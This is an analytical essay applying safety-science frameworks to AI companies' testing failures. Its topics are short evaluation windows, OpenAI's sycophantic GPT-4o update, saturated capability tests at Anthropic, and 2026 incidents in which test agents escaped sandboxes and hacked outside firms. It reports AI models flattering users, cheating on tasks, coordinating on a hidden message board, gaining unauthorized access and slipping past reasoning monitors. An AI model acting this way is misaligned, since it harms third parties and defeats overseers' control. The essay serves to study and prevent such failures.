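In July 2025, after both controversies, the European Commission published the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must normally let independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models. They must also give internal and external evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests. How much time is enough depends on the risk and how new the method is, but the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate amount for most risks and methods.

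OpenAI and Google are on the Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, and xAI signed this chapter. Yet most of the periods in the table are far shorter than 20 working days. SecureBio, for example, had GPT-5.5 for six weekdays. METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, which was 20 working days before the model's release if the first day counts, but METR's evaluation took three weeks.

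This does not prove that anyone broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example and a group running tests it has already built may reasonably need less. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what this means.

### One five-day test under three rules

Suppose a company gives an outside evaluator five working days to find out whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. Building hard enough tasks would take her three weeks, so she runs her old ones, sees nothing alarming and reports this accurately. The company releases the model, which turns out to be dangerous.

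If no rule covers testing time, nobody committed a violation by shortening it. The managers made what Reason would call a mistaken improvisation.

Now suppose the company has promised "appropriate" time. The managers can argue that five days were plenty for tests that already existed. The published report would look the same whether or not they believed this, so an investigator would have to find out whether they did, and made a mistake, or knew that the evaluator needed longer, and broke the promise deliberately.

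Under a rule requiring 20 working days of testing, the company is 15 days short, which anyone can check from the dates. An evaluator who carries on despite the shortfall, with no power to move the launch, commits a situational violation. The executive who chose the date doesn't have that excuse, because he could have complied by delaying the launch three weeks.

If a rule only required a fixed number of days for testing, a company could hand over an early checkpoint 20 days before launch and then keep training it, so the rule also has to specify the version. A fixed number would also delay small updates for little benefit. The Code addresses this by letting a company do without outside evaluators if a new model scores no higher than a safe predecessor on quick tests and no known difference makes it riskier. Evaluators could use the same comparison to check OpenAI's claim that its checkpoints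 are nearly identical to its final models, though quick tests are more likely to reveal a new ability than a new tendency to deceive.

### Could automation make short tests adequate?

OpenAI may be right that it needs less time for safety testing than it used to. Automated tools can try to jailbreak a model around the clock, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that checked the model's behavior on over 54,000 internal coding tasks, more than any team of people could check by hand in a week.

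How much automation helps depends on which part of the work is slow. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 40 chance of being found on each day of testing. Testers would find it 12% of the time in five days and 40% of the time in 20. If automation lets them do eight days' work in one, they can do 40 days' work in five, and the chance rises to 64%. But automation does this only for running tests. If an evaluator needs 12 days to design a new test and three to study the results, the work will take at least 15 days, even if the test runs instantly, and will not fit into five.

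Automated results can also mislead people who have no time to examine them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred from a variable's name that exactly one of the answers was right. OpenAI found this flaw by analyzing the models' transcripts. OpenAI also set up a group of health evaluations incorrectly, and corrected Astra's results 19 days after publishing them.

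A short test is much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards took six hours and showed that they needed work, but six hours without a jailbreak would not have shown that they were sound. Longer tests would also leave some risks unchecked. METR thinks future models might learn to evade a company's monitoring, and that ordinary pre-release tests can't check for this because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

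### Moving the deadline or changing the procedure

Treating shortened testing as a "situational violation" helps identify useful remedies, even where the label isn't strictly right. Disciplining hurried testers doesn't give them more time, so the company has to postpone the launch or change how it tests.

Postponing costs money, and pressure from competitors makes it harder. Charnock and colleagues also mention the staff time needed to support outside evaluators. They suggest following emerging standards, so that companies and evaluators spend less time negotiating terms, and appointing one person to coordinate the work.

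OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o was a good idea, because it would have let the company respond to a bad result without cancelling the launch. This is the kind of change Reason recommends, since it makes compliance easier. But as the Washington Post described it, the plan covered alarming test results and not unfinished tests.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had a similar gap in its procedures when it sailed from Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. According to *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the ship had only two officers to supervise three widely separated jobs, and the master assumed the doors were shut unless somebody told him otherwise. A company that launches unless its testers object also treats silence as confirmation. Requiring a positive report that the tests are complete would be safer. OpenAI has moved in this direction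 by introducing alignment evaluations that could block GPT-6 Astra from internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment.

Penalties could still help if they applied to executives, who can obey a 20-day rule, rather than to evaluators who are given only five days. To check whether an executive had complied, a regulator would need only the date the testers received the final version and the launch date.

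## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how testers' doubts lost to good metrics

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's test results had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had thought something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI has described this testing failure in more detail than any other, and lack of time does not seem to have caused it.

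OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The testers' doubts appear only in the second, much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. Readers of only the first would have assumed that nobody noticed a problem before the launch. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a computer outage, though both are OpenAI's descriptions of its own mistake.

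### From training to withdrawal

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Training for each update includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

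For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran the combined model through offline evaluations, sets of test questions that involve no real users, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Experts also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior felt slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares two versions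 by measures such as ratings and usage. The small number of customers who used the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if the update gave harmful encouragement to only one in a thousand, it affected half a million people.

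### Efficiency and thoroughness

In *The ETTO Principle*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2013) argues that people and organizations practically always have to choose between preparing an activity well and getting it done. He calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People check less when output has priority and get less done when safety does. *Push and Pull* (2009), a review in AeroSafety World of Hollnagel's book on the trade-off, notes that following every procedure to the letter invariably slows the work down. Employees sometimes do this deliberately, or "work to rule", to protest without a full strike. Nobody can be fully thorough all the time, so people normally rely on informal rules such as "it looks fine" or "someone else will check it later".

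The trade-off is one reason why work as done differs from work as imagined, which is how people assume a task is carried out. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) argues that the two can never match perfectly, because the people who write procedures are usually far from the work and have incomplete or outdated information about it.

Hounsgaard (2018), in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, gives an example from health care. A family doctor was supposed to read the full report of each patient's CT scan, but to save time for other patients he read only the heading. He expected the heading to include any unexpected finding that needed treatment, but the hospital's staff, following their own procedure, put only the main finding about suspected cancer there. Physicians at the spine clinic were also supposed to assess the scan, but normally didn't because the hospital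 and the family doctor had already checked it. Everyone had a sensible reason for what they did, yet an unexpected finding could get past all of them.

OpenAI's review depended on similar assumptions:

| Step | What OpenAI assumed | What went wrong | A slower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the changes | Changes that help separately also help together | Together they weakened the main reward signal | Test the changes in combination during training |
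| Offline evaluations | The tests cover the behavior that matters | None measured sycophancy | Turn existing research on emotional reliance into a release test |
| Expert testing | Experts will recognize a serious fault | They noticed something but did not identify it | Collect examples of what felt wrong and investigate them |
| Trial with users | People prefer responses that are good for them | They liked the sycophantic version | Follow users for longer and measure more than approval |
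| Launch decision | Good numbers outweigh vague doubts | The doubts were justified | Delay until someone has explained the doubts |

The trial with users was the weakest of these checks. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to help train the model, and they were also one of the measures it used to judge the model. Training that makes a model better at winning approval will raise its score on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. The training and the trial therefore shared a weakness, which the Swiss cheese model would describe as two slices with a hole in the same place. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

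Hollnagel also argues that managers' trade-offs matter at least as much as those of front-line workers, because managers often lack information about the work. Whoever approved the update probably saw clear figures from the trial and a much vaguer summary of what the testers felt. But OpenAI does not say that it rejected the slower alternatives to save time, so the trade-off is only a plausible explanation.

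### A mistake with a warning

The failure was a mistake, because a plan that relied so heavily on users' approval could not reliably produce a model that was good for them. It resembles the rule-based mistakes in Reason's scheme, because launching when the numbers look good is a reasonable rule for most updates, but OpenAI applied it to one where the numbers were misleading. It wasn't a slip, since staff tested and launched the version they meant to. Nobody seems to have broken a rule either. The Model Spec, a standard for the model's behavior, discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process did not require an update to meet it.

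The release process also had a latent condition. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but it had not made any of this work part of the process.

OpenAI's process gave no weight to the kind of warning its testers raised. Roger Boisjoly faced a similar problem before the *Challenger* launch, when he was asked to quantify his concern about the O-rings and couldn't. But Boisjoly opposed the launch outright and could explain what might fail, whereas OpenAI's testers had only a vague impression. Launching despite a weak warning was also far less reckless than it would be with a spacecraft, because OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, though it could not undo what users had done with the model's encouragement.

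### When a model passes every test

At Anthropic, the metrics have sometimes been more worrying than people's impressions of a model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Specialist teams test the model and write a report, another internal team criticizes the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had hoped to rule this out with short benchmark tasks, since a model that failed them could hardly do the whole job.

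Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cutoffs on those tasks. In one task, it made a program run 427 times as fast, against a threshold of 100, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. Researchers call such a test saturated, because models score too well for the result to be informative. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job, even with likely improvements to the tools around it.

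The survey was weaker than this suggests. METR examined it in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they all put the chance at 1% or at 40%.

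Five of them initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. Four then put the chance below 50%, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but thought people might feel less free to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. The survey's reference to abilities "we don't expect to see" may also have encouraged low answers.

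METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of customer use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Judgment can give the right answer, but it varies a lot from person to person. *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes estimates that Opus 4.6 raised productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%.

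*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* argues that if a model does very well on every test for an ability, the company should either presume the model has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic answers that its threshold is much higher than its tests, because real research takes sustained work over long periods. This is fair, since a test designed to rule out an ability may be too easy to prove that a model has it. But it leaves Anthropic without a test that can settle the question. When the company released Opus 5 in July 2026, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were still fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

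In 2025, OpenAI trusted good metrics over its testers' doubts. Anthropic also went with the more reassuring evidence in 2026, when it trusted calm employees over high scores. Two cases can't establish a bias. As a precaution, Anthropic did write a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk to the standard required above the threshold, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

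Anthropic (2026) describes its evidence on biological weapons as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill.

Computer-based tests already show large effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

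Finding out whether this advantage carries over to a laboratory takes much longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that studies of hands-on laboratory work have been rare, and either short or limited to ten participants or fewer. It tested models from the middle of 2025 and came out in February 2026. By the end of that month, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

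Anthropic had the same problem with an extensive laboratory trial that it supported. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies were finished. Like a short test, a slow trial is better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. If an old model helps novices a great deal, a newer and more capable one probably will too, but if the old model does not help, the newer one still might.

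Hollnagel, quoted by AeroSafety World, describes the same dilemma with the example of a radar operator who has to decide whether an approaching object is friend or foe. A wrong answer may be fatal, but so may waiting to be sure. Faced with this dilemma in May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. This works well when the safeguards are not too burdensome. The company instead judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next biological threshold, but warned that it was becoming harder to be confident about this.

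Later in 2026 Anthropic reached a similar judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the conclusion but criticizes the evidence. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had added no new automated tests for this threshold since May, and it did not report asking outsiders to check the result.

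Capability thresholds depend on a company getting a clear measurement before it has to decide. In practice, Anthropic has often had to decide from saturated tests, the opinions of a few people, or a trial of an older model. This was not a violation, because its framework left the final determination to the chief executive and the safety officer, and the company disclosed what it had relied on. Hollnagel would treat the gap between the plan and the practice as useful information about how the work is done. It suggests that some thresholds describe abilities that nobody can yet measure in time.

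### Can the trade-off predict anything?

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off can seem to explain too much, because an idea that fits every outcome doesn't predict any of them. A company can be called too efficient if it checks too little and has an accident, or too thorough if it checks for so long that it misses an opportunity.

Critics have made related objections to Safety-II, Hollnagel's wider approach of studying why work usually goes right. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, calls this and similar theories "untested propositions" and finds no peer-reviewed evidence that they improve safety. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, argues that terms such as "go right" are so vague that arguments that use them can become truisms.

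Hollnagel accepts that a trade-off is never wrong in itself. He says people demand thoroughness only when hindsight shows efficiency was the wrong choice. He argues that the same everyday adjustments produce both successes and failures, so nobody should expect to tell them apart by the trade-off alone. In his book, he says a risk assessment should study how normal work varies and identify the conditions in which this variation leads to good or bad results. Hounsgaard, who has worked with him since 2011, reports that the informal rules have helped her predict how work will vary and find the points where thoroughness is essential. Her report draws on her experience as a practitioner, so it does not meet Cooper's demand for a controlled test.

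Even with this reply, the principle cannot predict a particular accident, but it does predict that checking will decline when the pressure for output rises. A company could test this by comparing how many checks its staff skip when a launch date is fixed and when it is flexible. The prediction doesn't help much with the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI mentions no deadline. The contrast between imagined and actual work is more useful there, because someone could have written down the assumptions behind each step before the launch and asked whether anyone had checked them.

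### What would have caught it

OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy itself. For example, testers could describe the same bad plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and measure how much more the model praises the user's version. They would have to run this test on the final combination of changes and score the answers on whether the advice was sound, not whether users liked it. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

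A new test covers only a fault that somebody has already thought of, so the company also needed a way to act on doubts that testers could not explain. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious behavioral fault, and testers say something feels off in 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. After such a warning, the chance of a serious fault is about 17%. Good user ratings would not lower that figure if people like a flattering model at least as much as a sound one. A 17% chance may not justify cancelling an update, but it easily justifies spending a few days finding out what the testers noticed.

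Hollnagel recommends insisting on thoroughness at critical points where one part of a system hands over to another. Here, that was the handover from the expert testers to the people who approved the launch. Uneasy testers could have supplied a few troubling conversations, and someone with the authority to delay the launch could have been required to explain them before approving it. OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update or launch it, and did not mention this intermediate option.

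OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The commitment to block launches is the most important of these changes, but also the hardest to keep, because someone will have to delay a popular product based on a feeling. Recording every warning from testers and what came of it would help the company learn how often they are right.

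Monitoring after the launch caught the problem quickly because flattery is easy to see and users complained within days. It would work much less well for a model that occasionally sabotaged code or that behaved well whenever it recognized a test. Users might not notice such a fault for months, so the company would depend much more on what its testers noticed before release.

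## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: warnings that built up before an accident

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users noticed the problem immediately. In the summer of 2026, the company was much slower to recognize a more dangerous problem in models it was still testing, although some employees had seen signs of it in May. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability with reduced safeguards left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out a week later. The British sociologist Barry Turner described in the 1970s how warnings can build up like this without anyone putting them together.

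### Turner's model of man-made disasters

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Turner compared the public inquiries into three disasters. In one, waste from a coal mine slid down a hillside at Aberfan, Wales, in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. In another, a train hit a long, slow-moving truck on a level crossing at Hixon, England, in 1968.

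Turner's model begins with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and which precautions are good enough. During an incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs build up, sometimes for years, while people overlook or misread them. A triggering event then makes the problem impossible to ignore, and the old beliefs collapse. Finally, often after a public inquiry, people revise their beliefs and rules.

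Turner found seven common reasons why the danger grows and people miss the signs:

- Fixed beliefs leave no room for the danger. Other waste tips had slid before, but nobody at Aberfan considered that theirs might.
- Another hazard acts as a decoy. The people moving the truck at Hixon worried so much about the electric wires above the track that they overlooked the trains.
- Organizations ignore outsiders. People outside the main organizations had foreseen the danger at both Aberfan and Hixon.
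- Information is ambiguous, scattered among several groups or buried in other work.
- Strangers who don't understand the hazard make it worse.
- People fail to comply with existing regulations.
- People play down the danger as it emerges.

OpenAI had all three kinds of information problem that Choo (2008) describes in *Organizational Disasters*: blind spots, denial of risk, and structures that keep a warning from the people who need it.

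### From May to July 2026

The models worked as agents, copies of a model that each carry out a task on their own. OpenAI meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. Its technical report of August 26 reconstructs what happened instead and is the source of the dates below.

| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server, and some reached the internet without permission | Late in the month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
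| June 26 and 27 | Agents taking the hacking test gained control of the server | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4 to 6 | Heavy use by agents brought the server down | Responders discovered that agents had taken control of it, and repaired it |
| July 7 | | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
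| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 and 17 | | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 and 20 | Agents gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led investigators to stop the test and connect the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. Its investigators had been following up an alert about the company's own systems, and they saw no connection with Hugging Face until they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved.

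### Who knew what

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance when they dealt with the outage in early July. Yet an internal team had seen an agent use it in late May, and on-call staff had identified it on June 27. OpenAI does not explain why this information had not reached the leaders.

The monitoring systems also failed to alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

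The outage may have acted as a decoy. Responders had a broken server and a serious flaw in its software, both of which needed fixing. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they did not deal with the models' tendency to look for ways out. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

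Turner's model fits the triggering event less well. At Aberfan, nobody could overlook the disaster once the waste had slid. OpenAI did not notice the break-in itself, so the discovery on July 20 changed its beliefs instead.

### The scale of the attack

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most apparently never used the message board.

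The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them extremely long. They relied heavily on AI models to read these records and warn that the models made mistakes. OpenAI set the scope of the review, which covered June 26 to July 13 and left out the company's response. The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of which employees knew what comes from OpenAI alone.

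### Errors of judgment

The on-call staff made an understandable mistake on June 27. Alarms about hacking are normal during a hacking test, and the staff were right that the activity came from the test, but that did not mean the test was still under control. Reason would probably call this a rule-based mistake, since they applied a familiar explanation to an unusual event and treated it as routine.

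Restarting the tests on July 7 was harder to justify, because by then responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal server. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and apparently assumed this was enough.

Hindsight can make judgments too severe. The agents also used software flaws that nobody had known about, and some accidents come from beliefs that were reasonable at the time. But OpenAI does not rely entirely on this defense. It concedes in its technical report that some early signs "could have" led to an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, OpenAI says they "should have".

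### Latent conditions

The agents shared one set of credentials for the internal server, which OpenAI had given them for installing software. The server was also connected to the internet. This arrangement was convenient and did no harm as long as the agents used it only as intended, but it became dangerous when they began using it to communicate and to get around their restrictions.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, but OpenAI describes looking into this only after the incident. The first signs in May had also involved tasks that agents could not complete, in that case because files were missing.

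OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, since it could not measure an ability that the filters suppressed. But this does not explain why nobody was watching, because a test can be monitored without making the model less capable. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on these tests.

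OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because investigators had used what they learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior.

Responsibility was also split, because the incident was partly a security breach and partly a case of misalignment, and different teams dealt with each. OpenAI has since been working out which teams must respond to misaligned behavior, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. If these responsibilities had been clear in June, the on-call staff might have brought in someone who understood why the message board mattered.

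### Possible violations

Neither of OpenAI's accounts identifies an employee who knowingly broke a rule. The company had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, but only afterwards began to define which kinds of misaligned behavior staff must escalate. If no rule required the on-call staff to stop the test, their advice was a mistaken improvisation in Reason's terms. There is a separate dispute about whether the models had crossed the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which might have required stronger safeguards.

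On August 3, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. They blamed the company's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure safety. Inability and unwillingness are different failures with different remedies, and the letter does not establish which occurred.

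The letter argues that OpenAI had been warned. It quotes press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's restrictions, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests. Disconnecting the monitoring could be a violation, but only if staff did it against a rule, and the quoted passage does not make clear whether people or models did it. The trouble keeping up with data sounds more like a latent condition.

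The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents, protect whistleblowers and stop tests of advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely. Preserving documents is especially important because internal messages could show whether anyone understood the danger in June and chose to continue. A long ban on such tests would have a drawback, since OpenAI uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena later in August.

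### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, whenever it can use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June 27 test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. If the alert had counted as severe under the new rule, staff would have needed a good reason to let the test continue. Engineers faced the opposite burden of proof before the *Challenger* launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe.

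The company has also isolated its tests more thoroughly and is training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. In Turner's terms, these changes belong to the stage of revised beliefs, because OpenAI no longer assumes that a test environment will contain a model just because it has no direct internet connection.

OpenAI had still not managed to prevent escapes after the changes, though it may have become better at noticing them. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months.

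### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments, had noticed.

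On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed the tests in which this happened. A broader search of 481 million records found no other case as serious. The four incidents do not include one in which Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved during the UK AI Security Institute's own testing.

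Anthropic's main failure was in detection. OpenAI's staff saw several signs and misjudged them, whereas Anthropic seems to have had no comparable warning because it wasn't looking closely enough. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three incidents for about three months. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent months strengthening its security that spring, but this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

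The two companies also shared some problems. In several of the Anthropic tests, Claude looked for another target when it could not reach the intended one. Similarly, OpenAI's agents went furthest when their tasks were impossible. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved, to state what is off limits, and to check before every test that the environment is sealed. It also admits that its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which resembles what happened at OpenAI on June 27.

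Anthropic revised its explanation as well as its procedures. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude appeared to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers changed the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

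Anthropic tested whether various monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens did reliably catch them. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI's new safeguards depend heavily on reading models' reasoning, so they could have a similar weakness.

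### Safeguards on models used inside the company

Companies normally put filters and monitoring around the models their customers use, but may not do so for models used by employees or in automated tests. At a briefing on September 29, Alan Chan of the AI policy think tank GovAI said that companies often had not deployed safeguards on models used internally. According to Gioino, Chan considered this "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents but did not name one. Chan also suspected that the evaluations companies publish do not always represent how they use the models internally.

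The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support part of this warning. Both companies ran powerful models without the protections they give the public, and discovered the results late. But these were hacking tests for which the companies had deliberately removed some safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about models that employees use for ordinary work. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, and Anthropic had been monitoring its own since before the summer.

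The safeguards in OpenAI's public products might have made a large difference. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with those products' instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. There is little reason to leave safeguards off for ordinary internal work, where nobody needs to measure what a model can do without them. A company that must remove them for a test can compensate with stronger isolation and constant monitoring.

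### What incident reporting could have caught in June

If OpenAI had required staff to report any unapproved internet access by an agent, and any unapproved communication between agents, to one person with the power to stop a test, the team that saw both in late May would have filed a report. The person who received it would then have recognized the pattern on June 27, when on-call staff discovered that agents in the hacking test were using a message board, with two weeks left before the break-in.

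Stopping the test that day would have caused little extra disruption, since the outage interrupted OpenAI's hacking tests a week later anyway. But if responders had only repaired the server and restarted, as they did in July, the agents would probably have found another way out. The reports would have helped most by showing that the same behavior had appeared in training weeks earlier, and so could not be a fault in one server or one test. OpenAI could then have kept the tests stopped until it had turned on its monitors and removed the impossible tasks.

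An early report from OpenAI could also have helped other companies. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had used exposed Hugging Face logins in May. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but an early report could have prompted Hugging Face to look for such logins. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public announcement, stopped its hacking tests the same day and identified three incidents the next day. If OpenAI had shared what its staff saw in June, Anthropic might have found these incidents about a month earlier, though not in time to prevent the ones from January and April.

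Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did. A company that reports voluntarily also risks creating evidence that may be used against it. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records of any earlier incident in which its models had gained unauthorized access to a system. METR knew its review might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers, and this affected some of its editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. As with car makers' risk analyses, requiring companies to report near misses would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

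## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: changing a safety rule instead of breaking it

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their testing rules after the break-ins of 2026, but in February of that year Anthropic had loosened a more important rule. Since 2023 its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pause work on a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. This was not a violation, because Anthropic's board can change the policy. Research on drivers and offshore workers is of little help here, because they can't rewrite the rules that hinder them.

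### From the first version to version 2.2

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had such a framework. It relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. ASL-3 mainly protects against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

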